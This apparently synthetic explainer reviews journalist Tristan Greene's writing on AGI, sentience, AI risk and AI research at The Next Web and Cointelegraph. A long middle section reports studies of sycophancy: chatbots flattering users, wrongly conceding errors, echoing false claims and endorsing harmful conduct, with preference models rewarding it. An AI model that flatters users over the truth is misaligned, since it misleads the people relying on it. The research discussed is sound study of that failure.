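# Tristan Greene's AI reporting at Cointelegraph

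## Who is Tristan Greene, and what had he argued about AI before Cointelegraph?

Tristan Greene is an American technology journalist who has covered artificial intelligence for The Next Web, a technology news site, and Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site. At The Next Web, he argued that the big AI companies were overselling their systems, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical AI able to do any intellectual task a human can) was probably about a century away, and that nobody had given a good reason to call a chatbot sentient. He wrote most of this in the first half of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and Greene moved to Cointelegraph the following spring, so all his work there dates from the AI boom that ChatGPT started.

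### Career

Greene spent ten years in the U.S. Navy, as an information systems technician and shipboard engineer, before he became a journalist. According to his Live Science biography, he started at The Next Web as an intern in 2017 and eventually became managing editor of Neural, its section for AI and "deep tech". He announced Neural on The Next Web around the start of 2020 as a blog for "human-centric" AI news and analysis. He had also covered crypto before joining Cointelegraph, writing for The Next Web in 2017 about a protocol for cryptocurrency contracts.

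Greene almost certainly joined Cointelegraph in April 2023 and worked there for about twenty months. *Greene departing Cointelegraph* (Roush, 2024) reported on 24 November 2024 that he would leave the following month in a restructuring, and that he had been with the company "since April". That would normally mean April 2024, but his Cointelegraph bylines go back to about June 2023.

Roush gives Greene's final title as deputy U.S. news editor. *Tristan Greene*, an entry in Prowly's media database, gives it as deputy news editor and lists eleven of his last stories. None is about AI. They include reports that Microsoft's shareholders voted against holding Bitcoin, Coinbase dropped its plans for Turkey, and a cruise line began selling an annual pass for Bitcoin. Greene has since returned to science journalism, and according to Live Science he volunteers at the Center for AGI Investigations,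 where he looks into claims that AGI is emerging.

### Artificial general intelligence

In May 2022 DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, unveiled Gato, a model that could perform more than 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Greene responded on 13 May with a column in The Next Web, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022). He compared Gato with OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model (LLM), which is a system that learns to predict text. DeepMind had been working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) for over a decade and OpenAI since 2015, but he wrote that neither had solved the first problem, building an AI that can learn new things without training. He likened Gato to a games console with 600 games stored on it, and argued that AGI needed one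 game that you could play 600 ways. He concluded that AGI probably would not arrive "in our lifetimes", though he did not rule it out.

The console comparison is a bit off. Greene called Gato "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly", but in the same column he quotes DeepMind's description of it as one network that uses the same weights for every task, so it wasn't a bundle of models. Greene also quotes the researcher Mike Cook making a weaker point that still holds, which is that Gato couldn't easily pick up another ten or fifty tasks, though an outsider might suppose it could.

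A day later Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, answered on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He mentioned only "someone's opinion article", but Greene took it to be his, as did Al-Sibai in *Google Says It's Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*. De Freitas meant scale in a broad sense. He thought AGI would follow once researchers made models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data, and that "philosophy about symbols" would not help. Readers who knew the field recognised that last remark as a swipe at the scientist Gary Marcus, who argues that AI has to learn from how humans reason and represent concepts.

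Greene's reply in The Next Web, *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, relies heavily on Marcus, who had just described Gato as brilliant at moments and utterly uncomprehending at others. Greene added that Gato, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E all needed hard filters against bias and gave inconsistent results. He could not see how scale would fix this, because human problems don't always have one solution that a machine can learn. He called the labs' work "very important" but said the machines were no smarter than a toaster. He now thought AGI was decades away, "centuries, perhaps".

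De Freitas and Greene mainly disagreed about whether large, well-built models would be able to learn something new without prior training, or whether that ability differs in kind from what such models do. De Freitas asserted that they would, Greene doubted it, and neither had much more than intuition to go on. Greene also said he was pessimistic because Gato was so impressive. The more narrow systems could do, the further off a general one looked to him. On that reasoning, it is hard to see what a lab could have shown him, short of AGI itself, that would have counted as progress towards it.

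Later that month, in The Next Web's *Why the heck does big tech think human-level AI will emerge from...*, he challenged the assumption behind scaling. The essay makes two arguments, one much stronger than the other. The stronger one is that nobody can certify AGI. If DeepMind announced it and Microsoft disagreed, no organization or metric could settle the matter. Greene rejected the Turing test because it rewards a machine for fooling people. The computer scientist Alex Dimakis had proposed a tougher version in which the machine must convince an expert judge for ten minutes, but Greene suspected that something like GPT-3 would soon pass it without understanding anything. The argument is good, but it also counts against him, because without a metric for AGI he can't show that it is a century away.

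Greene's other argument was that brains "may actually be quantum systems", in which case a classical computer working in ones and zeros might never produce real intelligence. Two paragraphs later, he was 99 per cent certain that human intelligence came out of quantum effects, but he gave no evidence for the added confidence. He did call the idea a "fantasy", though, and allowed that one of the labs might find the "secret sauce" at any time.

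His fullest and most careful statement is *The long uncertain road to artificial general intelligence*, an op-ed published in Undark on 2 June 2022. In it, he defined AGI as a machine that could learn anything a human can, given the same access to information and without huge amounts of data. Such a machine, if put in a robot, would learn tennis as a person does, by swinging a racket and getting a feel for the game. He compared current deep-learning models to librarians who are only as good as the libraries they are given, whereas a general intelligence would find its own data and work out which of it mattered. He therefore doubted that deep learning *alone* would lead to AGI, expected that the field would need a new conceptual approach, and guessed that AGI would arrive in the "early-to-mid 2100s". He ended by hoping that DeepMind would prove him wrong.

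Greene thought AGI was possible and desirable, but that bigger models wouldn't be enough and that it would take until roughly the next century. This is much milder than "never", and it is the position to compare with his later work. One commenter on the op-ed called the date "STAGGERINGLY conservative" and thought 2030 was possible. A more fundamental objection there was that if better training can get a model past every test it fails, a machine could play the part of an intelligent being perfectly, so sceptics need to propose a test that training could not pass even in theory. Greene had described the tennis robot, but had not set a limit on how much it could practise.

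He could also be careless when he wrote for beginners. In The Next Web's *A beginner's guide to AI: Machine superiority*, also from May 2022, he claimed that no machine could outperform a typical human at any task except through speed and chance. He dismissed victories at chess and Go because he thought they took only probability and the prediction of the next move, and he wrongly gave chess as an example of a game with hidden information. He described AI as a tool like an axe, which fells trees better than bare hands do but can't do anything without a person. The claim about tasks was an exaggeration in 2022 and is now plainly false, but it shows how much he excluded from "intelligence".

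### Sentience

In the Undark op-ed, Greene distinguished sentience from AGI. The tennis robot, for example, learns well but has no thoughts or emotions. The distinction matters morally because philosophers often treat sentience as the basis of moral status. Philosophy Now's *AI and Human Interaction* explains that if something has moral status, its wellbeing matters for its own sake.

Greene had a firm view of the claims people made for existing machines but hardly any view on whether machines could be sentient at all. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI might already be sentient. Yann LeCun of Meta disagreed, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl held that faking consciousness amounts to having it. Greene responded in The Next Web with *Who gets to decide if an AI is alive?*, which rejects scientists, the courts and the press as judges of the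 question. He argued that scientists couldn't agree on what they were looking for, and that the courts barely understood existing technology, citing an American judge who barred prosecutors from using an iPad's pinch-to-zoom. In the press, he wrote, experienced reporters struggled to be heard over colleagues who repeated company press releases. He left open whether machine sentience was impossible, far off or already here, but said it would be pragmatic to prepare for it, starting with a working test.

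Then in June Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed in the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Greene called the idea "ridiculous and dangerous" in The Next Web's *Bad things will happen when the AI sentience debate goes mainstream* (2022). He argued that Lemoine had no evidence, only a feeling backed by his authority as a priest, and that LaMDA was producing the kind of text Google had designed it to produce. Greene's scepticism was not unusual. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, opened by saying that if AI researchers could agree on anything, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

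The label "sceptic" least fits Greene's November 2020 piece in The Next Web's *Neural's guide to the glorious future of AI*. He deliberately treated AGI and sentience as the same thing and listed five ways conscious machines might come about: quantum computing, a new kind of calculus, an exact copy of the brain's networks, a mind that emerges unnoticed in cloud servers, and alien technology. He was partly joking and said he was wearing his optimist's hat, but he called the quantum route "entirely plausible" within a couple of centuries. He also wondered whether copying the brain might let people become immortal by moving their consciousness into artificial brains, an idea usually called mind uploading. He still assumed that deep learning would fail or need a serious overhaul, so he doubted the industry's chosen method while being fairly open to stranger ones.

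### Risk

Greene's signed opinion writing from 2022 dealt with AI risks closer to biased software than to human extinction. In his LaMDA column, he worried mainly that someone could use thousands of chatbots to influence voters, since a chatbot that has learned from much of the internet could probably argue politics better than the average person on social media. A machine needs no inner life to persuade people, so he could consistently call LaMDA both a dumb chatbot and a threat to democracy, though he recognized that this might seem odd. His precedent is less convincing. He stated that chatbots with memes swayed the 2016 US election, which is a much stronger claim than that they took part in it, and he did not show how anyone measured the effect.

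The Next Web ran a series on AI and extinction whose instalments don't agree with one another. The first, *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse: Misaligned objectives* (2019), deals with machines that pursue a goal in ways their makers never wanted, like Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the planet into a paperclip factory. It calls current AI "dumb" but criticizes companies and governments for not taking existential threats seriously. It argues that with so much money and so many people at work, an accidental breakthrough is a real possibility, and that the only protection is that nobody yet knows how to build such a machine. *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse: Killer robots* (2020) dismisses an AI-led war on humanity as very unlikely, because a rational machine would gain nothing from violence. It warns instead about dictators and executives with swarms of small, cheap drones.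 The argument about rationality misses the paperclip case, in which the machine destroys people as a side effect, without hostility.

It is safer to attribute the views in this series to the site than to Greene, although the 2019 guide calls deep learning "mere prestidigitation", and Greene used the word "prestidigitation" in all three of his May 2022 pieces on Gato and scaling. His LaMDA column suggests that he thought the danger lay in what people would do with AI. He spent little time there on loss of control to a superintelligence, but he did not argue that it was impossible.

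### Columns and news reports as evidence

All of this comes from writing in which Greene was free to say what he thought. Cointelegraph attaches a notice to its opinion pieces saying that the views in them are "the author's alone"; it appears, for example, under a repost of Ng's *Dear crypto writers*. News reports come with no such assurance. An editor may assign the story, cut it and write the headline, and most of the sentences relay what other people have said. When a reporter writes that a company expects AGI within three years, readers don't learn what he expects himself. Greene's choices of what to cover and whom to quote against whom are some evidence of his views, but an editor may have made either choice.

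Even in Greene's opinion pieces, a reader could easily mistake his views. The headline of the Gato column ends with humans "never" achieving AGI, but he refuses to use the word "never" in the text. His answer to de Freitas ran under a headline that reports de Freitas's opinion, and much of the article consists of long quotations from de Freitas and Marcus, so a careless reader could credit Greene with the views of either. The headline of an earlier article he wrote for The Next Web, "Research indicates the only defense against killer AI is not developing it", attributes to research a claim that would be striking for a sceptic to believe.

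## How did Greene report AI research and the AI-crypto boom?

At Cointelegraph, Greene often reported on new AI research in short news stories. Two from 2023 covered papers on chatbots that flatter their users and on how ChatGPT's launch affected the prices of AI-themed crypto tokens. Both findings were real, but the headlines overstated them. Tom Mitchelhill, Helen Partz and Andrew Fenton also wrote about AI for Cointelegraph, so the site's coverage as a whole can't be used to judge Greene's own work.

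### Sycophancy

In October 2023, Greene covered a study from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, under the headline "Humans and AI often prefer sycophantic chatbot answers to the truth". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than the truth. Researchers had suspected for a couple of years that it came partly from a standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

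In RLHF, a crowd-worker compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which scores any new response by how much people would probably like it. They then adjust the chatbot until its responses score highly. But raters can only reward truth when they recognise it. Suppose a user believes a false claim about a diet, and one response explains the mistake while the other agrees and adds some plausible detail. A rater who knows nothing about diets may well pick the second. If enough raters do that, the preference model scores agreement highly and the chatbot learns to agree with users.

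Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first checked whether real products behaved this way. They tested five assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2) on four tasks:

- **Feedback.** The assistants commented on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They were more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it.
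- **Standing firm.** After an assistant answered a factual question, the researchers replied that they didn't think that was right and asked if it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- **Answering.** When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. That was Llama 2; GPT-4 held up best.
- **Repeating errors.** The researchers credited 15 famous poems to the wrong poets and asked for an analysis. The assistants often went along with the false attribution, although they could name the right poet when asked.

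All this is good evidence that chatbots flatter people, but the evidence is more mixed on whether people and AI *prefer* the flattery, which is the subject of Greene's headline.

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses that crowd-workers had already compared and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and the workers also favoured truthful responses.

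The more direct test paired a persuasive sycophantic answer with a truthful one for each of 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time when the truthful answer was a bare correction. When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually rated it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who compared the sycophantic answers only with truthful answers that included explanations, also tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

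So "often" is a poor description of the human result. The paper's phrase, for both humans and preference models, is "a non-negligible fraction of the time". The test made flattery harder for the raters to reject because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and they couldn't look anything up. But they were judging someone else's mistake, and flattery aimed at another person is presumably easier to reject. For the AI half of the headline, "often" is defensible if the comparison is with a curt correction, though a reader could easily take "AI" to mean the chatbot rather than the scoring model behind it.

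Greene's text was more careful than his headline and repeated the "non-negligible" wording, and an editor may have written the headline anyway.

The paper also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when RLHF began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. During RLHF, biased feedback and repeated errors became more common. But repeated errors and deference to wrong suggestions both fell when the researchers instead generated up to 32 answers and kept the one that the same preference model scored highest. Sharma and colleagues concluded only that human preferences play a part in sycophancy.

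Greene wrote that there didn't appear to be an antidote. That was fair if he meant a complete fix, but partial ones already existed. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic results from the Claude 2 preference model by showing it a conversation in which the user had asked for the truth. They also listed methods that other researchers had proposed, including combining more people's ratings, helping raters, extra training on artificial examples, and having AIs debate each other. One of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much a better preference model could achieve. They asked a chatbot for 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception and then picked the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A hypothetical preference model that always favoured the truth still picked one about 25% of the time, presumably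 because the chatbot hadn't written a truthful answer in those cases.

Three years later, the problem remains unsolved. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* summarises a study that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on personal dilemmas. Some came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers chose posts where the forum's users thought the poster had. On these and on general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than humans did. On a separate set of prompts about harmful conduct, some of it illegal, the models endorsed the behaviour 47% of the time.

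Cheng's team then had more than 2,400 people discuss dilemmas with sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots. People trusted the sycophantic responses more and were more likely to want to use those chatbots again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. Yet they rated both kinds of chatbot equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery.

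This makes Greene's headline look more accurate than it did in 2023, at least for personal advice. Anthropic's raters mostly chose the truth when a stranger had a fact wrong, but Cheng's participants, many of whom were discussing their own quarrels, liked the flattering AI. More careful fact-checking by raters therefore won't solve the flattery problem for a company that trains on what its users enjoy.

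The 2023 and 2026 percentages shouldn't be read as a trend. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways in which researchers measure sycophancy, and criticised the field for not testing how people perceive it. The Stanford experiment partly fills that gap. Researchers still disagree about the cause, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests. Cheng's team found that they could make models less sycophantic by modifying them, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

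### Token prices after ChatGPT

Greene's other report, "AI-related crypto returns rose up to 41% after ChatGPT launched: Study", appeared on 5 June 2023. Mahidol University's *Media coverage*, a list of press about one of the researchers, confirms his byline and gives the article's length as 394 words.

The researchers, Aman Saggu of Mahidol University in Thailand and Lennart Ante of the Blockchain Research Lab in Germany, studied AI-related crypto-assets, which are tokens tied to projects that say they provide or use AI. SingularityNET, for example, runs a marketplace for AI services, and Numeraire is the token of a hedge fund that trades on AI predictions. In *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (2023), they asked whether ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 raised the value of these tokens, even though the projects had no direct connection to ChatGPT.

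Because the whole crypto market moves around, measuring ChatGPT's effect on AI token prices requires an estimate of what they would have done without it. The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in AI tokens after the launch and subtracts the change in ordinary coins. This works only if the two groups were moving in parallel beforehand, and Saggu and Ante got mixed results when they checked. So they used a newer version, *synthetic* difference-in-differences, which builds a better comparison by giving some ordinary coins more weight than others.

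Suppose that in the month before the launch, an AI token gains 5%, coin A gains 6% and coin B gains 2%. A blend of three-quarters A and one-quarter B also gains 5%, so it serves as the comparison. In the month after the launch, the AI token gains 30%, A gains 12% and B gains 4%, so the blend gains 10%. The AI token's gain has risen by 25 percentage points and the blend's by 5, so the estimated effect is 20 points. Weighting A and B equally would have given 21. In the real method, the blend has to track the AI tokens over many days, though it may stay a constant distance above or below them. The method also gives more weight to the days before the launch that most resemble the period after it.

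Saggu and Ante used daily data from October 2022 to the end of January 2023 and two lists of AI tokens. The price-tracking site CoinGecko had a narrow list, which gave them 16 tokens. Its rival CoinMarketCap had a broad "AI and Big Data" category, which gave them 86. They compared each group with a basket of the largest ordinary coins, and also with two S&P indices of smaller ones. The main estimates of the extra return were:

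| Comparison | 16 tokens, one month | 16 tokens, two months | 86 tokens, one month | 86 tokens, two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket of large coins | 11.2% | 36.4% | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Same basket, adjusted for trading volume and market value | 10.7% | 35.5% | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| S&P index without large coins | 15.6% | 41.3% | 4.0% (not significant) | 12.2% |
| S&P index without the very largest coins | 14.0% | 38.9% | 2.4% (not significant) | 9.8% |

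For the narrow group, the effect was 10.7 to 15.6% over one month and 35.5 to 41.3% over two. Greene's 41% is the top of the second range. "Up to" makes the headline technically correct, but the figure comes from comparing one small group of tokens with one index, and its standard error is about 10 percentage points. Ordinary difference-in-differences gives the same 41.3% as the more complex method, probably because with a single index there are no coins to blend.

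The bigger problem is that Greene left out the broad list of tokens, which gained only about 10 to 13% over two months, roughly a third as much as the narrow list. His readers therefore couldn't see how much the result depends on which tokens count as AI tokens. In his defence, Saggu and Ante's abstract leaves out the broad list too. But they explained in Crypto Valley Journal that they had used two lists to test their result on different definitions.

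Mahidol lists about a dozen sites that then carried the headline or a version of it, and a couple of them changed "up to 41%" to an "Impressive 41% Surge". The researchers weren't restrained either. In the popular summary of their work on CoinGecko, AI tokens reach "remarkable highs" and ChatGPT's effect on the market is "transformative".

The study is decent evidence that something lifted these tokens after the launch while the broader market was gloomy. Saggu and Ante also found that, after the launch, the 16 tokens tended to rise on days when Google searches for "AI" or "ChatGPT" rose. There was no such link before the launch, and ordinary coins showed none at any point in that comparison. Prices had a much weaker link with financial newswires, which the researchers used as a stand-in for professional investors' attention. They concluded that small investors did most of the buying. These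 findings fit hype as an explanation fairly well.

The study doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise, though. Search volumes explained only 2 to 9% of the variation in returns, and some people may have searched for AI because the tokens were already climbing. The two-month estimates also include the effects of anything else that favoured AI tokens in December and January. Even if ChatGPT did cause the rise, the study doesn't show whether buyers had reasonably decided that AI services had a brighter future or were buying anything with "AI" in the name. It would help to know whether the projects gained customers and whether the prices lasted, but the data stop on 31 January 2023.

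### How much Greene added

In October 2023 Greene also reported on Anthropic's attempt to let the public help choose a chatbot's values. In *Anthropic built a democratic AI chatbot by letting users vote* (2023), he explained what guardrails are and why chatbots give canned replies to requests about violence, which is useful for a crypto audience. But he wrongly described the model as tuned by Anthropic's "user community". According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the participants were about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. They voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. The mistake matters because a company's users are a self-selected group, and "democratic" better describes a process that samples the public, even if it includes only Americans.

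Greene was more willing to judge in a report from that September, Cointelegraph's *Scientists create 'OpinionGPT' to explore explicit human bias* (2023). Researchers at Humboldt University of Berlin had used posts from Reddit forums to tune Llama 2 to give biased answers, such as those a conservative or a teenager might give. Greene doubted that the result captured the biases of real groups of people rather than those of whoever posts on particular forums. It's a good objection, and a similar one would have improved the token story, where the result also depended on how someone had drawn up the groups.

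These four articles are a small sample, but they have much in common. Greene was good at identifying who had done the research and explaining technical terms to newcomers. He was weaker on the details readers need to judge a result, such as who took part or what the researchers compared. The articles contained few opinions. In 2022 he had complained about reporters who repeat company press releases. At Cointelegraph he did use research papers, but two of the four stories were about Anthropic's own work, and he mostly relayed the company's account.

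Greene's choice of subjects fits his old scepticism fairly well, since flattery and bias are both failings of large language models. The token story fits it least. He had spent much of 2022 accusing big tech of overselling AI, but when a study suggested that investors had bid up a group of tokens because an unrelated company released a chatbot, his article led with the study's largest number.

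## What did Greene write at Cointelegraph about AGI, digital minds and AI risk?

Greene seems to have written little under his own name at Cointelegraph about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the dangers of advanced AI. Two articles from October 2024 show his views most clearly. In a playful piece about dead people trading crypto, he argued that nobody had shown human-level AI to be possible. He gave almost no opinion in the other, a news report about an OpenAI adviser who resigned and warned that the world wasn't ready for AGI.

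### Mind uploading

The first article was headlined "AI 'mind uploads' could allow the dead to trade forever". Its premise is that a digital copy of your brain could keep trading after you die, which suits a crypto audience because crypto markets never close. But Greene wrote that he knew of no peer-reviewed research showing that human-level AI or mind uploading was even possible, and of no science suggesting that a copy would be the same person. If the copy isn't the same person, then something with the dead person's memories would be trading, not the dead person.

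The optimist in the article is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about the benefits of AI, that same month. Amodei calls uploading "almost certainly possible in principle", but he mentions it only to explain why he left it out. He thought technical and social obstacles would probably keep it from happening within five to ten years of the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He also gives "uploaded minds" as an example of the science-fiction talk that stops people taking AI's benefits seriously.

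Amodei himself hoped that advances in biology would lengthen human life. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and that lifespans might double to about 150. People alive today might then survive until further advances let them live as long as they liked, though he said there was no guarantee that biology would allow it.

Greene's first argument combines claims about AGI and mind uploading, which need different evidence. Matter can produce human-level intelligence, since human brains do. Anyone who thinks a computer can't do the same has to say what brains have that computers lack. In 2022 Greene suggested quantum effects, without evidence. Uploading has no such precedent, because nothing in nature copies a mind from one body into another. Greene's demand for research is therefore much more reasonable for uploading than for AGI. It is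 also a fair response to Amodei, who gives no argument for "almost certainly" and says only that the topic could fill an essay.

How much the missing research should count against AGI depends on whether anyone could have produced it by 2024. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that AGI is possible. If they also think researchers would have had a 90% chance of proving this by now if it were true, the lack of proof should cut their estimate to about 9%. But if the only convincing proof would be to build an AGI, they should expect no proof in 2024 whether or not AGI is possible, and their estimate should stay at 50%. The second case seems closer to the truth, because engineers don't usually publish a proof that a machine is possible before they build it.

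The argument works better against confident predictions. Someone who says AGI will arrive in three years needs evidence for the date, and a chart of past progress is weaker evidence than a working machine. Amodei was fairly open about this. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer, and described his predictions as educated guesses.

People who expect AGI soon mostly reply by pointing to trends. According to the American think tank Brookings, the industry's standard version of this argument comes from a June 2024 essay by the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He estimated how quickly computing power and algorithmic efficiency were growing, and compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a clever high-school student. By his estimate, another jump of that size would take AI to roughly expert level by about 2027. The Brookings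 article rejects the industry's view that such systems are only years away.

Amodei thinks the trend might continue because a simple goal, such as predicting text, can produce very complex abilities if a system has enough data. He thinks this also helps explain how intelligence evolved so easily. If he is right, there may be no missing ingredient for researchers to discover, though he admits that not everyone in AI accepts this. His view is nearly the opposite of Greene's in 2022, when Greene expected the field to need a new conceptual approach. The disagreement depends on whether more training gives a system a general ability to learn or just a longer list of things it can do, and we can't tell which from a lack of peer-reviewed possibility proofs.

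Greene's second argument is about personal identity, and it isn't clear what science could contribute to that question. If surgeons copied your brain perfectly, the copy would remember your childhood, pass every personality test and insist that it was you, whether you had survived as the copy or had died and left behind an imitation. No experiment on the copy could show which had happened. So Greene was probably right that no science suggests a copy would be the same person, but there is no scientific evidence against it either.

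Philosophers argue about it with imaginary cases. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes a surgeon who proposes to cool your body to 10°C and stop your heart for an hour while repairing a blood vessel in your brain that is likely to burst. Your neurons would stop communicating. Most people would presumably say that the patient who wakes up is still you. If they're right, you can survive a complete pause in brain activity, which suggests that your survival depends on the structure that stores your memories and character. Someone who believes in uploading can then ask why that structure has to stay in the same tissue.

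The obvious answer is that the surgical patient keeps the same brain and the upload doesn't. Copying also raises the problem of duplicates. If the surgeons made two copies, each would have an equal claim to be you, but they would be two different people. And if they made a copy while you were still alive, you probably wouldn't agree to be killed just because the copy existed. These cases make Greene's doubts about identity look reasonable, though many philosophers would respond that survival doesn't require strict identity, and that having a copy carry on your projects might be nearly as good.

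The crypto premise doesn't depend on any of this. A blockchain checks only whether you have the private key, the secret code that authorises a transaction. A copy with the key could trade whether or not it was really you, and so could another person or a simple trading bot without human-level AI.

Two factual claims in the article are wrong. Greene wrote that generative adversarial networks (GANs) underpin ChatGPT and Claude. ForkLog's *Scientists warn that superintelligent AI threatens humanity* explains that a GAN has two parts, a generator that creates images and a discriminator that evaluates them. Developers train the two against each other, so the generator gets better at producing fakes as the discriminator gets better at spotting them. ChatGPT and Claude are large language models. They use a design called the transformer (the T in GPT) and learn mostly by predicting the next bit of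 text, without a discriminator.

The preference model used in RLHF looks a bit like a discriminator, but it isn't trained to catch fakes. Greene's mistake is surprising because he had written a column for The Next Web about Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of GANs. It also matters a little for his argument. The case for expecting AGI from today's systems rests on what prediction can achieve at a large enough scale, and a reader who thinks chatbots are GANs can't follow that case.

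Greene also made the small, understandable error of calling Amodei a co-founder of OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) attributes the initial planning in late 2015 to "Greg and Sam" (Greg Brockman and Sam Altman), and Amodei joined the following year. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* recounts that he rose to vice president of research, then left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela.

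### Miles Brundage's resignation

Later that October, Greene reported that Miles Brundage was leaving OpenAI, where he was senior adviser for AGI readiness. Greene called AGI "theoretical", relayed Brundage's warning that nobody was ready for it, and listed other people who had recently left the company. He didn't say whether he found the warning convincing. "Theoretical" was an ordinary way to describe AGI at the time, though someone who knew his 2022 columns might see a hint of doubt in it.

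Brundage's warning is more precise in his own post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He writes that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world isn't either. He adds that OpenAI's leaders probably wouldn't dispute this, and that it doesn't settle whether everyone is on track to be ready in time. He calls AGI "an overloaded phrase" because it makes people imagine a single threshold. By readiness, he means the ability to develop and govern increasingly capable AI safely.

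That makes "theoretical" a slightly misleading word for this story. It's natural if AGI means what Greene meant by it in Undark, a machine that learns as broadly and efficiently as a person. But Brundage expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years at most, and those systems wouldn't need to meet Greene's definition. Someone who thought AGI was a century away could still have good reason to worry about what Brundage described.

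Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. He wanted to publish more freely, he wanted to be less biased, and he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. On bias, he wrote that people often dismiss claims about rapid progress as hype when they come from industry. Greene had dismissed such claims himself, so Brundage was leaving partly to become someone a sceptic like Greene might believe.

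Other journalists were much less neutral. Obsolete's *End of an Era* complained that Brundage had buried the news that OpenAI was disbanding his team, and took his exit as another sign that the old OpenAI was "dead". Fortune (2024) discussed his exit alongside an earlier dispute over what people at OpenAI could publish, in which Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

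Brundage's account was milder. He said some limits on publishing were reasonable for a company, recent additions to the board were steps in the right direction, and people who could get a job at OpenAI should usually take it. His team's economists would move under the new chief economist, and the rest would join other teams. He was still on good terms with the company and may have softened his account out of politeness, but he didn't describe a collapse. Greene's flat report is closer in tone to Brundage's post than Obsolete's is, although a list of departures encourages readers to draw Obsolete's conclusion.

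The list also gives the wrong date for the departure of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist. It places his departure in the month after that of Jan Leike, who led the company's Superalignment team with him, but both left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported on 17 May that Leike had resigned and that OpenAI had dissolved the team. In June, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* that Sutskever had left the month before. Greene may have confused Sutskever's resignation with the launch of his new company.

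Greene made a more important slip in the opening, where he wrote that Brundage would join or start another AI firm. Further down, he quotes Brundage as saying that he planned to start or join a nonprofit, which he did. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that in 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a think tank that wants independent auditors to check AI companies' safety and security claims using non-public information from the companies. Fortune (2026) covered its public launch on 15 January 2026. "Another AI firm" makes it sound as if Brundage was leaving for a competitor, when he was leaving because he no longer wanted to work for the companies he was studying.

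### Extinction

Greene reported on extinction risk at least once, when he covered an early 2024 *TIME* interview with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. According to OODA Loop's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*, LeCun talked about the barriers to AGI and called the claim that AI could threaten humanity's existence "preposterous". He also defended Meta's policy of releasing its models openly.

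LeCun was at one end of a wide range of opinion. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that January on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, most of whom thought the risk was real but small. Greene and LeCun both doubted that language models would lead to AGI, but Greene's choice to cover LeCun doesn't necessarily mean he agreed with him about the risk, since a famous scientist calling a popular fear preposterous is newsworthy regardless of the reporter's views.

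Neither side here would meet the standard Greene set in the uploading article. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds that AI will kill everyone, and insiders who quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability of catastrophe, are guessing. LeCun had no peer-reviewed proof of safety either. It seems odd to treat the absence of proof as a reason to relax when neither side can prove its case.

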